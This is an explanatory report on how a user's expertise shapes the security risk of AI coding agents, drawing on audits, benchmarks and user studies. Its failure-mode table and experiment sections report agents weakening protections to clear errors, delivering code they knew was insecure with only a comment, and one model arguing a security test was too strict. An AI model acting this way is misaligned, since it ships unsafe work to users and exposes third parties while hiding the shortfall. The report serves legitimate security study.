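# How the user's expertise changes the risk of AI coding and security tools

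## What expertise means here and how it bears on risk

AI coding tools write software from instructions in ordinary language. AI security tools search software for weaknesses, which users may want to fix or exploit. People with no training in programming now use both. A person's skill affects what they ask the tool for, whether they notice a fault in the result, and how much damage the fault can do once other people depend on the software. More skill does not always mean less risk, partly because skilled people tend to work on systems where mistakes do more harm.

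In an invented example, a hair salon owner who cannot read code asks an AI tool to build a website where customers can book appointments. She books a test appointment, receives the confirmation, sees the booking in her calendar, and publishes the site. Each confirmation page has a web address that ends in the booking number, such as 1041. Anyone who changes the number to 1042 can see the next customer's name, phone number and appointment. Her test could not reveal this flaw because she opened only her own booking. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) lists the same kind of flaw among the main problems in AI-built applications already online.

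### The tools and the flaw

A coding assistant suggests code, and a person decides whether to use it. A coding agent takes a person's instructions, then edits files and runs commands by itself, and can also put the finished software online. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples.

The line between the two is not sharp. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, define six levels of autonomy by what the tool may do without permission and what a person still approves. At level 0 the tool completes the line that a programmer is typing. At level 1 it answers a request with a fragment of code, which the programmer copies or ignores, and at level 2 it proposes edits across many files for the programmer to accept or reject. Tools at level 3 run commands,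 so a mistake can affect the user's machine as well as the code. The user often controls these tools through permission prompts, in which the agent asks for approval before it takes an action. At level 4 the agent works without step-by-step approval and a person reviews the finished product. At level 5 it starts maintenance jobs unasked, within policies that people set. The level depends on how someone uses the tool, so the same agent can run at level 2 for a programmer who approves each change and at level 4 for the salon owner, who approves a working website and never looks at the code.

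Her way of working is called "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for programming in which people accept AI-written code with little inspection. The term has since broadened, and *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) describes a range from minimal review to structured testing with a human in the loop. The salon fits the narrow sense, which is building software by describing it to an AI and reading little or none of the code.

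The fault in her site is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. Several cover accidents as well as attacks, which fits this case because a customer who mistyped their own booking number would also land on a stranger's page.

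More exactly, the site lacks access control, the rules in a program that determine who may read or change what. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that ranks security risks to web applications, puts broken access control first on its list. Adding a login does not fix the problem, though it is the remedy most laypeople would think of. MITRE's *CWE-862*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a message board that checks each visitor's name and password, then displays whichever message the visitor requests by number. A registered user can therefore type in other numbers and read other people's private messages. Besides establishing who someone is (authentication), the program must check whether that person may see the particular record requested (authorization). The salon's site would have to check, every time a page opens, that the booking belongs to the logged-in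 customer.

Flaws of this sort are easy to miss because nothing breaks. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, includes a similar example, in which ChatGPT wrote code that lets visitors upload files to a website. The uploads work as intended, but visitors can overwrite other files on the server. Automated source code analysis also has limited effectiveness at detecting missing authorization, according to MITRE, partly because some pages should be public, and a scanner cannot easily tell a public price list from a customer list that someone forgot to protect.

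A secure default, meaning a protection that is on unless someone turns it off, removes some of the risk even for owners who know nothing about security. For example, if a database refuses every request that no rule expressly allows, a forgotten rule leads to an error message and a complaint instead of a leak.

### Four kinds of expertise

Whether the salon owner is a novice depends on the kind of expertise. She has taken bookings for twenty years. She knows that a colour treatment occupies a chair for two hours and that the junior stylist does not work on Mondays, and she would notice within days if the site ignored either fact. This is domain expertise, which is knowledge of the problem that the software should solve, with or without coding skill. If she has also used AI tools every day for a year and has learned how to phrase a request and what to try when the agent gets stuck, she has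 tool experience as well. She lacks programming experience, which is practice in writing software, and security experience, which is training or work in protecting it. The missing check on booking 1042 falls within these last two areas.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) rates people's expertise on the task they are doing, whatever their job title. One of its examples is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but tells the agent exactly which rules a reconciliation script must apply, and catches the case that the script gets wrong at the end of the month. On this scale, the accountant is an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language, is a beginner. The rating makes sense for predicting whether the script will do the accounts correctly, but it is no evidence that the accountant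 would notice if the script gave strangers access to the ledgers.

Developers can also have programming experience without security experience. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked developers how many years they had programmed and, separately, whether they had taken security courses, earned a security certificate or degree, or worked in security. All 159 had at least a year of development experience, but 63 had no security experience of any kind. Experience with AI tools needs its own measure as well. The computer science students in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had on average 5.4 years of coding experience but only 16 months of coding with AI. A count of years can therefore measure the wrong kind of experience, and *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) warns that neither experience level nor familiarity with AI is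 a reliable proxy for attention to security.

### Three risks

Some of the harm falls on the user who gave the instruction. An agent that can run commands can delete their files, run up their bill for rented servers or publish their passwords.

The salon's customers are in a worse position. They did not choose the tool and cannot inspect the site, but it exposes their phone numbers. Economists call the harm that one person's choice causes to others an externality. Insecure software creates many externalities because a leak may do little harm to the publisher but a lot to the people in the database.

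Deliberate misuse differs from both because the user wants the harm, as when someone asks an AI tool to find a way into somebody else's system. Here skill raises the risk, since the knowledge that would help the salon owner protect her customers would also help an attacker rob them. The owner and the attacker may even make the same request, such as asking where a site is weak.

To describe what AI adds in such cases, researchers speak of uplift, how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses it as a ratio:

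U = performance with AI ÷ performance alone

A person who completes 2 tasks out of 10 alone and 6 with AI has an uplift of 3. A person who goes from 8 to 10 has an uplift of only 1.25 but is still more capable. For someone who could do nothing alone, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, however modest the achievement. So a large uplift among beginners does not by itself make them more dangerous than experts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also criticizes the word's inconsistent scope. RAND, a research institute, applies it to any increase in human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. The broader sense is more useful for security work, where defenders use the same tools.

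Skill levelling happens when AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, which narrows the gap between them. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) calls generative AI a "skill-leveling tool" for this reason. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, argue that the effect depends on who has to judge the output. Weaker users gain most if the AI's answers are reliably good or an expert has already checked them. If users must sort good answers from bad ones themselves, those who already know the subject have the advantage. The salon owner meets both situations in one afternoon. She can see that the calendar works, but she lacks the knowledge to judge whether the customer list is safe.

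### Expected harm

A simple model helps to keep these influences apart. It covers accidental harm, to the user or to third parties, and leaves out deliberate misuse. The US standards agency's definition of risk, which ND-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for the American defence industry, quotes, makes risk typically a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. For AI-written software the likelihood divides naturally into three steps:

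expected harm = chance that the request yields a vulnerability × chance that the user misses it × chance that someone exploits it × loss

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A user can miss a flaw only if it exists, and an attacker can exploit it only if it reaches the published software. Exploitation needs its own factor because a vulnerability does no harm until someone capable of using it can reach it, as IEEE, the engineers' association, explains. Many flawed websites never attract such a person.

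Skill probably has its largest effect on the chance that a user misses the flaw. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. The paper's example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a vulnerability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite error, rejecting correct output, under-reliance.

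Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. When a perfectly calibrated person makes judgements with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct (Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). Good calibration does not prevent overreliance. The salon owner may know that she cannot tell a safe site from an unsafe one and still publish hers because she wants to open bookings on Monday.

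Now some numbers, all of them invented. Let one unit be the loss if strangers exploit the flaw in the salon's site. Suppose the owner's request yields a vulnerability with a chance of 0.25, she misses it with a chance of 0.9, and someone exploits it with a chance of 0.2. Her expected harm is

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.045 units.

An expert programmer misses flaws half as often, but works on the payment system of a chain of shops, where the loss would be 4 units. With the other chances unchanged, the expert's expected harm is

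0.25 × 0.45 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.09 units,

twice the novice's. This does not mean that the expert's skill is useless, which becomes clear when the two people change places.

| Expected harm (invented numbers) | Salon site, loss of 1 unit | Payment system, loss of 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Expert | 0.0225 | 0.09 |

The expert halves the harm on either system. The expert's total is higher than the salon owner's only because their work is different, and it would match hers only if the expert missed flaws a quarter as often as she does. Skill therefore makes a given piece of software safer (the comparison within a column), even though skilled people can account for more harm per project (the comparison across the diagonal). The diagonal comparison depends as much on who works on what as on how well they check.

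The number of projects matters too. If novices publish 10,000 sites like the salon's and experts build 1,000 systems like the payment system, the novices' projects cause 450 units of expected harm and the experts' cause 90. With these figures, the novices' total exceeds the experts' whenever there are more than two novice projects for each expert project. These totals may understate the harm from novices' projects, because if one popular tool leaves the same flaw in thousands of small sites, an attacker can write a single program that tries them all. That makes it worthwhile to attack sites that are too small to target individually. The chance of exploitation would then rise above 0.2 for each site.

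The loss can also be split by who bears it. Suppose the salon owner bears a tenth of the unit of loss and her customers bear the rest. Her expected loss is then 0.0045 units and theirs is 0.0405. A security check that cost 0.01 units and reliably found the flaw would be well worth buying for the owner and customers together, but if she considered only her own losses, she would be right to refuse it.

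## How the user's request affects the security of the code

The salon owner expects her coding agent to handle security unasked, as a builder would fit a lock on a front door. She describes the opening hours, the length of each treatment and the junior stylist's days off, but doesn't mention that customers should be able to open only their own bookings. The chance that her request leads to a vulnerability, which is the first factor in the expected harm, therefore depends on what the agent does without instructions.

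### Why security requirements go unstated

Users usually add a requirement to a request either because they thought of it beforehand or because they tried the result and saw something wrong. Trying the result reveals most faults. If a booking site puts two customers in one chair, its owner notices and asks for a repair. But trying the site does not reveal a missing access check, because the site looks the same to her with or without it. She would have to think of the check beforehand, and she does not know that such checks exist.

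*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that imports documents from compressed archives. It handles every ordinary archive correctly, but an attacker can build an archive that makes it write files outside its own folder. Even a user who looked for flaws would miss some of them. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write part of the password check for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The code accepted and rejected passwords correctly, but it responded slightly faster for some real accounts than for nonexistent usernames. An attacker who timed the responses could therefore work out which usernames were real.

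Users rarely raise security later in the conversation either. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 1,214 English-language conversations in which ChatGPT had produced flawed code. Most of the users' follow-up messages asked for more code or for bug fixes, and only six were about secure coding.

People who know about security also leave it out of their prompts. The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* could name common types of vulnerability and describe good authorization practice, yet their first prompts contained no security requirements. They planned to catch problems in review. The paper calls this the "prompting gap" and attributes it partly to the tools, which encourage people to describe what the software should do. An expert and a novice may therefore send an agent similar requests, although the expert can fall back on review.

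### An audit of 200 published applications

Junquan Deng, Zhiyu Fan and Ruijie Meng audited software already online to study what agents build from such requests. Their paper, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, reported 1,471 vulnerabilities when it was released in June 2026. A later revision counts 1,186.

To find AI-built applications, they searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, for traces of Claude Code, which leaves a configuration folder in the projects it works on, and Lovable, a website where people build applications by chatting with an AI. They kept projects of some substance in which an AI had made the first saved version and the large majority of later changes. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them for the web. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between its first and last saved changes. Roughly one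 in nine had a working public address, and the team randomly selected 200 of these.

Two coding agents each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. Another AI step then merged duplicates and removed weak candidates. Two of the researchers checked the remaining candidates by hand and counted a vulnerability only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. Their agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

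To check whether the method overlooked flaws, two security researchers who had not helped design it also audited 20 of the applications without seeing its results. They found no flaws that it had missed, but with only 20 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15% (a rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases). On Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop that OWASP maintains for practice, the method found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities.

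Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median vulnerable application had six. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. Broken access control, the salon's problem, was the largest category and affected 64% of applications. Injection, in which a program treats a visitor's input as a command or as part of the page, affected 54%. Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had fewer vulnerabilities each than those with more than 20,000, but more per thousand lines (0.85 against 0.22). Only 15 applications were in the smallest group, but these figures give no reason to assume that a simple site is safe.

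The researchers did not measure the builders' skill, so the audit does not show how skill affected these numbers. According to Jha and colleagues, professional developers tend to use agents in editors and terminals, while non-programmers build through conversational platforms. Claude Code is the first kind of tool and Lovable is the second. Deng, Fan and Meng analysed Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found similarly high rates of vulnerability and similar causes. If Lovable's users were less skilled on average, skill made little visible difference. This is only weak evidence, because the choice of tool is a poor measure of skill and many projects showed signs of several agents.

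The study also has no comparison group of human-written applications. The paper lists OWASP's figures beside its own, including a 3.74% rate for broken access control, but warns against comparing them directly because they come from different software and methods. The 91% is evidence that vulnerabilities commonly survive until publication when an agent does most of the work, but not that human programmers would have done better.

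### Eight ways in which the flaws arose

For each vulnerability, two of the researchers read the code, its change history and any comments beside it, then labeled how the flaw had arisen. They merged their labels into eight failure modes and grouped these into three classes. In a memory defect, the agent loses track of a protection that the project needs. In an objective defect, the agent puts a working result ahead of a safe one. In a knowledge defect, the agent or the user does not recognize what security requires.

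| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it | 110 (9.3%) |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it | 50 (4.2%) |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The design is good enough for a demonstration but unsafe in real use | 174 (14.7%) |
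| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent removes an error by weakening a protection | 100 (8.4%) |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The instructions ask for something unsafe and the agent builds it | 9 (0.8%) |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on something that does not exist, such as an invented encryption command | 13 (1.1%) |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code lacks a necessary protection that the request did not mention | 658 (55.5%) |
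| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a security step to the user, who does not take it | 72 (6.1%) |

In one case, the agent wrote a login page before the database had a place to store passwords. It left a note in the code to add the password check later, and the page logged users in without one. Nobody added the check, so anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in as that customer.

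Hidden security rules account for more than half of all the vulnerabilities, and the salon's missing check would be one of them. The label involves some guesswork because the researchers had the code and its history but generally not the conversations behind it. If a user had asked for a protection and the agent had ignored the request, the finished code could look the same as if the user had never asked. The count of insecure instructions is also uncertain because, as the paper notes, the researchers could recognize these only when they survived in the project's files or comments.

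The user's skill matters most directly in user-dependent security. In one project, the agent exported the database into backup files and assumed that the user would keep them out of the public copy of the code. The user published everything, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced developer would probably have excluded the files routinely, but a novice may not know to do so. Skill could also prevent some vulnerabilities outside the 6.1%, because a skilled user could have stated a hidden rule in the request or noticed afterwards that it was missing.

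### Replaying the requests

The audit compares different people who built different things with different tools. To isolate the effect of the request, Deng, Fan and Meng ran an experiment that kept the task the same and changed one condition at a time.

They selected 70 vulnerabilities from seven of the eight failure modes, leaving out hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw was introduced, asked an agent to build the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. In the baseline, the agent ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and received a short prompt in the style of a non-expert. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. Every prompt asked for the same function, and none revealed which security rule was at stake. They ran each combination three times, for a total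 of 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Configuration | Difference from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Professional prompt | Detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Self-check prompt | "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Polished prompt | "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Production prompt | "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
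| Security-hardening skill | A reusable set of security instructions for the agent | 25 | 11.9% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 | 26.2% |

The salon owner could add the phrase "ready for production" to her request without knowing anything about security. The phrase cut the rate by more than half, and for hidden security rules the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The researchers suggest that the phrase makes robustness part of the task, so the agent does not treat the work as finished when the feature runs. The security-hardening skill lowered the rate about as much, and a toolmaker could load it for every user. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped.

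The researchers drew cases from each of the seven failure modes, so hidden security rules make up a smaller share of the sample (22 of 70) than of the audit. Weighting the failure modes by their frequency in the audit changes the rates only slightly, to about 25% for the baseline, 42% for the professional prompt and 8% for the production prompt.

Identical runs sometimes gave different results. The 70 vulnerabilities and eight configurations make 560 combinations, and in 123 of them the three identical runs did not all end the same way. A user who gets a safe result from a prompt once therefore cannot assume that the next result will be safe. Using a stronger model helped only up to a point. Terra had about a third fewer failures than Luna, but Sol, the strongest of the three, did no better than Terra.

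In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent acknowledged the risk in the record of its work but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a comment in the code or a recommendation instead of a fix. A programmer who reads the comment can act on it, but the salon owner won't see it because she never opens the code.

### What the professional prompt says about experts

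The 45.7% rate for the professional prompt is the experiment's most surprising result because it seems to imply that experts get less secure code than novices. The rate rose in all seven failure modes. The researchers concluded from the records of the runs that the agent followed detailed instructions more literally and had less room for its own judgement about security. An agent may treat a twelve-step specification as complete, and any step beyond it as a departure from the instructions.

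Wu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when security specialists reviewed 120 failed attempts by six models. One model, Kimi-K3, did only what the specification spelled out. When its own tests turned up a security problem, it produced an argument that the test was too strict. The benchmark sets the same problem at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of a project, with the most detailed instructions for the smallest. None of the six models wrote secure code more often on the smallest tasks than on the largest, which fits the explanation. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that when an agent fills a gap in existing code, the surrounding code may lead it to rebuild the original vulnerable version.

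Even if literal obedience is the right explanation, the experiment tested the effect of detail, not expertise. The researchers wrote the professional prompts themselves and deliberately left out the relevant security rule. A real security expert could write an equally detailed prompt that includes that rule. The result probably applies better to the engineers with the prompting gap, who know how they want a feature built but don't think about security when they ask for it.

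Users who know a little about security may also make the code less secure by specifying a weak method. In one audited project, the instruction file told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and then to publish the result with the code. The agent complied, and anyone who found the key could decode it in minutes. A user who had never heard of ciphers would have left the method to the agent, which might have chosen a better one. Deng, Fan and Meng therefore advise users not to supply technical details they do not fully understand.

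### Asking for security outright

A novice who cannot write security requirements can still paste in somebody else's. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested the effect of adding such requirements to 100 descriptions of web applications. Claude Code and Codex each built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, which made 400 applications. The added paragraph was always the same. Its requirements included storing passwords only in scrambled form and letting users act only on their own records. The salon's site lacked the second rule.

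Automated scanners reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and 13 to 14 with it. The reduction was 35% after adjusting for the tool, the programming language and the complexity of the application, and it was similar for both tools. It was about 40% for the simpler applications and 26% to 30% for the more complex ones.

Scanners reported these flaws, but nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. Most of the improvement came from settings that scanners can easily check, such as the security instructions a site sends to a visitor's browser. Scanners are bad at detecting missing authorization, according to MITRE's catalogue, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sentence about users' own records would have protected booking 1042.

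The paragraph also led the agents to install more ready-made packages of other people's code, because they treated the requirements partly as a list of features to build. The average number of packages listed per application rose from about three to more than six. Among applications that had no users or accounts and were written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, 95% included a login or session package when the agent had received the paragraph, compared with 45% when it had not.

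Severe problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, while severe warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. The additional warnings came from three packages. The 67 applications that used at least one of the three averaged about five severe package warnings each. In 12 applications, the agent happened to choose alternatives that do the same jobs, and those applications had no severe package warnings. A developer who knows the packages could name the alternatives in the prompt. Someone who has pasted in a paragraph without understanding it will not know that there was a choice, or that packages need updates after the site goes online.

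More specific instructions also help. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code 56.1% of the time in one benchmark, and 68.6% of the time when the prompt named the weaknesses that the hidden tests would check. In those additional cases, the model was able to write secure code but hadn't been told which weaknesses to avoid. But users need security experience to name the right weaknesses in advance.

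### What agents do when nobody mentions security

Benchmarks can show whether agents write secure code when the user doesn't mention security. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each task, they removed the code that contained the vulnerability and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded. The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of the tasks.

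Across all six models, the share of attempts that produced working and secure code varied by type of weakness: 34.3% for memory handling, 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program reveals data that it should withhold. Wu and colleagues explain that careful programmers check memory limits as part of writing good code, and agents often do the same. But who may see which data depends on a policy that an agent cannot infer from the code.

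The salon owner has no programming experience, but she knows better than any agent who should see a customer's phone number. She knows enough about her business to write a requirement in ordinary language, such as "Customers may see only their own bookings", but nothing prompts her to do so.

A general reminder to write secure code does not fill this gap. Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with four models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of results that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and by about 16 points for two other models, but hardly changed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most tasks still remained insecure. Results for information exposure remained among the worst, presumably because a general request for security does not specify which data are private.

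### SusVibes and the newest models

Zhao and colleagues released SusVibes, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, in December 2025. Its 186 tasks come from open-source Python projects and cover 79 types of weakness. To create each task, they took a change that had repaired a known vulnerability, went back to the version before the repair, and removed the whole affected feature. An AI then wrote a request that described what the feature should do, without any security guidance. The agent had to write the feature again, typically about 175 lines in a project of more than 200,000. The project's ordinary tests showed whether the new code worked, and the tests that came with the original repair showed whether the old vulnerability was back.

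Human programmers got all of these features wrong the first time, so the tasks are harder than average and the scores do not represent agent-written code in general. The scores also are not evidence that agents do worse than people, because the programmers' own first attempts would score zero.

In the original experiments, SWE-agent, a research tool, running the model Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code more often than any other agent. It completed 57.0% of the tasks, but 79% of its working solutions contained the vulnerability, so only 11.8% of the tasks had code that was both working and secure. The agents in these runs had already received a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only to 15.1%. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list,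 that share was 14.5%, and the share of tasks it completed fell to 50.0%.

These gains are much smaller than those from the single sentence that Wu and colleagues added, partly because SusVibes tested its hints on prompts that already included a reminder. The models are also more than a year apart. Andročec suggests that security instructions help most when an agent builds an application from scratch, because the agent chooses all the settings, whereas many are already fixed in an existing project. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many tasks in the newer benchmark are also set in existing projects and the reminder still helped there.

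Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks and keeps a public ranking. The company asks agents to follow good security practice without telling them where the risks are. It also withholds credit when an agent copied or remembered the published fix. Removing these cases lowered Claude Opus 5's score for working and secure code from 46.4% to 32.4%.

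By June 2026, the highest score in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A few days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last two columns of the table are derived from the two before them.

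| Agent and model | Test date (2026) | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 57% |

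When a user publishes whatever works, each published feature is now less likely to contain a vulnerability. However, the share of requests that produce working but insecure code has not fallen. Out of a hundred requests, Claude Sonnet 4 returned about 48 features that worked but contained the flaw, and Claude Fable 5.1 returned about 50. Sonnet 4 often returned features that did not run and so would not have been published, which means that a larger share of its working features were insecure.

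## Whether users notice faults in AI-written code

Working but insecure code does harm only if the user publishes it, so the next factor in the expected harm is the chance that the user misses the flaw. In the invented salon example, that chance was 0.9 for a novice and 0.45 for an expert. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how people check AI output, how often they miss faults and how sure they feel. Most also looked at whether experience made a difference.

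### Running the code and reading it

A user can check code by running it and looking at the result, or by reading it and working out what it would do. Running it is easier and requires no programming experience. But Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* that a test gives the program's result for only one set of inputs. The salon owner's test, for example, covered only her own booking.

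The owner could find the flaw in her site by making two bookings under different names, logging in as the second customer and entering the first customer's booking number. The test takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of code, but to think of it she would have to suspect that one customer might be able to see another's booking. Security experience improves testing largely by teaching people which faults to suspect.

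Reading the code can cover every input at once, because the code contains the rules for all of them. But reading can miss security flaws, because many of them are omissions. The code for the page that displays booking 1042 contains no wrong line, so a reader has to know that a check belongs there and notice that it is missing.

### How people say they check

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked scientists who write code to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they had judged the result. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output and 19.4% reading the code. Only 2.8% mentioned an automated test suite, and 2.0% asking another person. Most respondents worked or studied at American universities, and half had programmed for more than six years.

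Professional developers reported reading AI-written code more, but not much more thoroughly. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. Running the code was again the most common check (73.3%), followed by tracing its logic mentally (66.4%). A quarter said they read every line before running the code. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately.

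The two surveys had different results on experience. O'Brien and colleagues found that the methods varied little with years of programming. In Latif and colleagues' survey in Bangladesh, the share who read every line was between 10% and 13% in each group with up to seven years' experience, but 50% among those with 8 to 15 years and 53% among those with more. This may be because O'Brien and colleagues counted whether people mentioned reading the code at all in one remembered episode, whereas Latif and colleagues asked how thoroughly people usually read it. The jump at eight years is also based on only 41 people, who were describing their own diligence.

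Experience was more clearly related to confidence. Less experienced scientists rated the AI's ability to do the task above their own, while more experienced ones rated their own ability higher. But the scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked. It correlated most strongly with their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Someone who ran the code once may therefore feel as sure of it as someone who read it. The survey could not establish whose confidence was justified, because nobody tested the code.

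Almost all the surveyed developers in Bangladesh (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that they later found to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read the code more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Latif and colleagues warn that general conscientiousness could explain part of this, because the same people reported both their habits and their bugs. Some of the cases show how reading could have helped. One respondent described an AI-written fix that silently disabled the program's checks on what users typed in. The program still ran, so a quick demonstration did not reveal the fault.

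People also accept code they have doubts about. One developer, a recent graduate, kept output he distrusted because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. He planned to "fix the code later if there is any bug". Better detection of faults alone would not solve this problem, because these users already suspect the code.

### Business users who read explanations

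People who cannot read code can ask the AI to explain it in plain language. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well this works with ten professionals in marketing, sales and business development. All had a university degree and used marketing data at work, but none had professional experience in programming or data science.

The participants judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television maker. The AI model Llama 3.1 70B had written and run the code for each analysis, then explained its method and results. Virk and Liu corrected any explanations that did not describe the code accurately. The participants saw only the explanations and listed any shortcomings they found.

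The study's conditions encouraged participants to be suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, which made skimming harder. The three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

Even so, the group did not consistently detect any flaw. Only one person spotted many of the flaws, and nobody spotted some of those that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed this although they worked in marketing. They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one, which suggests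 that users might also miss flaws like the salon's.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people to test clearer explanations. When the explanation set out the AI's method in numbered steps, eight of nine readers noticed the mistake about prices. When it also listed two alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. But on four other tasks, readers who saw alternatives found the most flaws. People differed in how well they recognized that an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the differences.

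The study's small groups make it weak evidence about which format works best, and newer models make fewer mistakes than Llama 3.1. Its more important result is that domain expertise did not carry over to an unfamiliar technical explanation. The salon owner would still notice a double booking because she would see its consequences, but the marketers had to imagine a method's consequences from a description.

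### Programmers who judge single lines

Even programmers may not have time to read all the code an agent produces, so some researchers have proposed giving them something shorter to review, such as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. Correct assertions can catch faults in code that nobody has read.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. All 86 participants knew Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each judged about ten assertions that older OpenAI models had written for short functions. Participants saw the function and a description of its purpose, and could assume the function was correct. Each of the 26 functions had one correct and one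 incorrect assertion, so about half of the assertions people saw were wrong.

The participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not their answer was right. It was poorly calibrated, because it gave no indication of which judgements to double-check.

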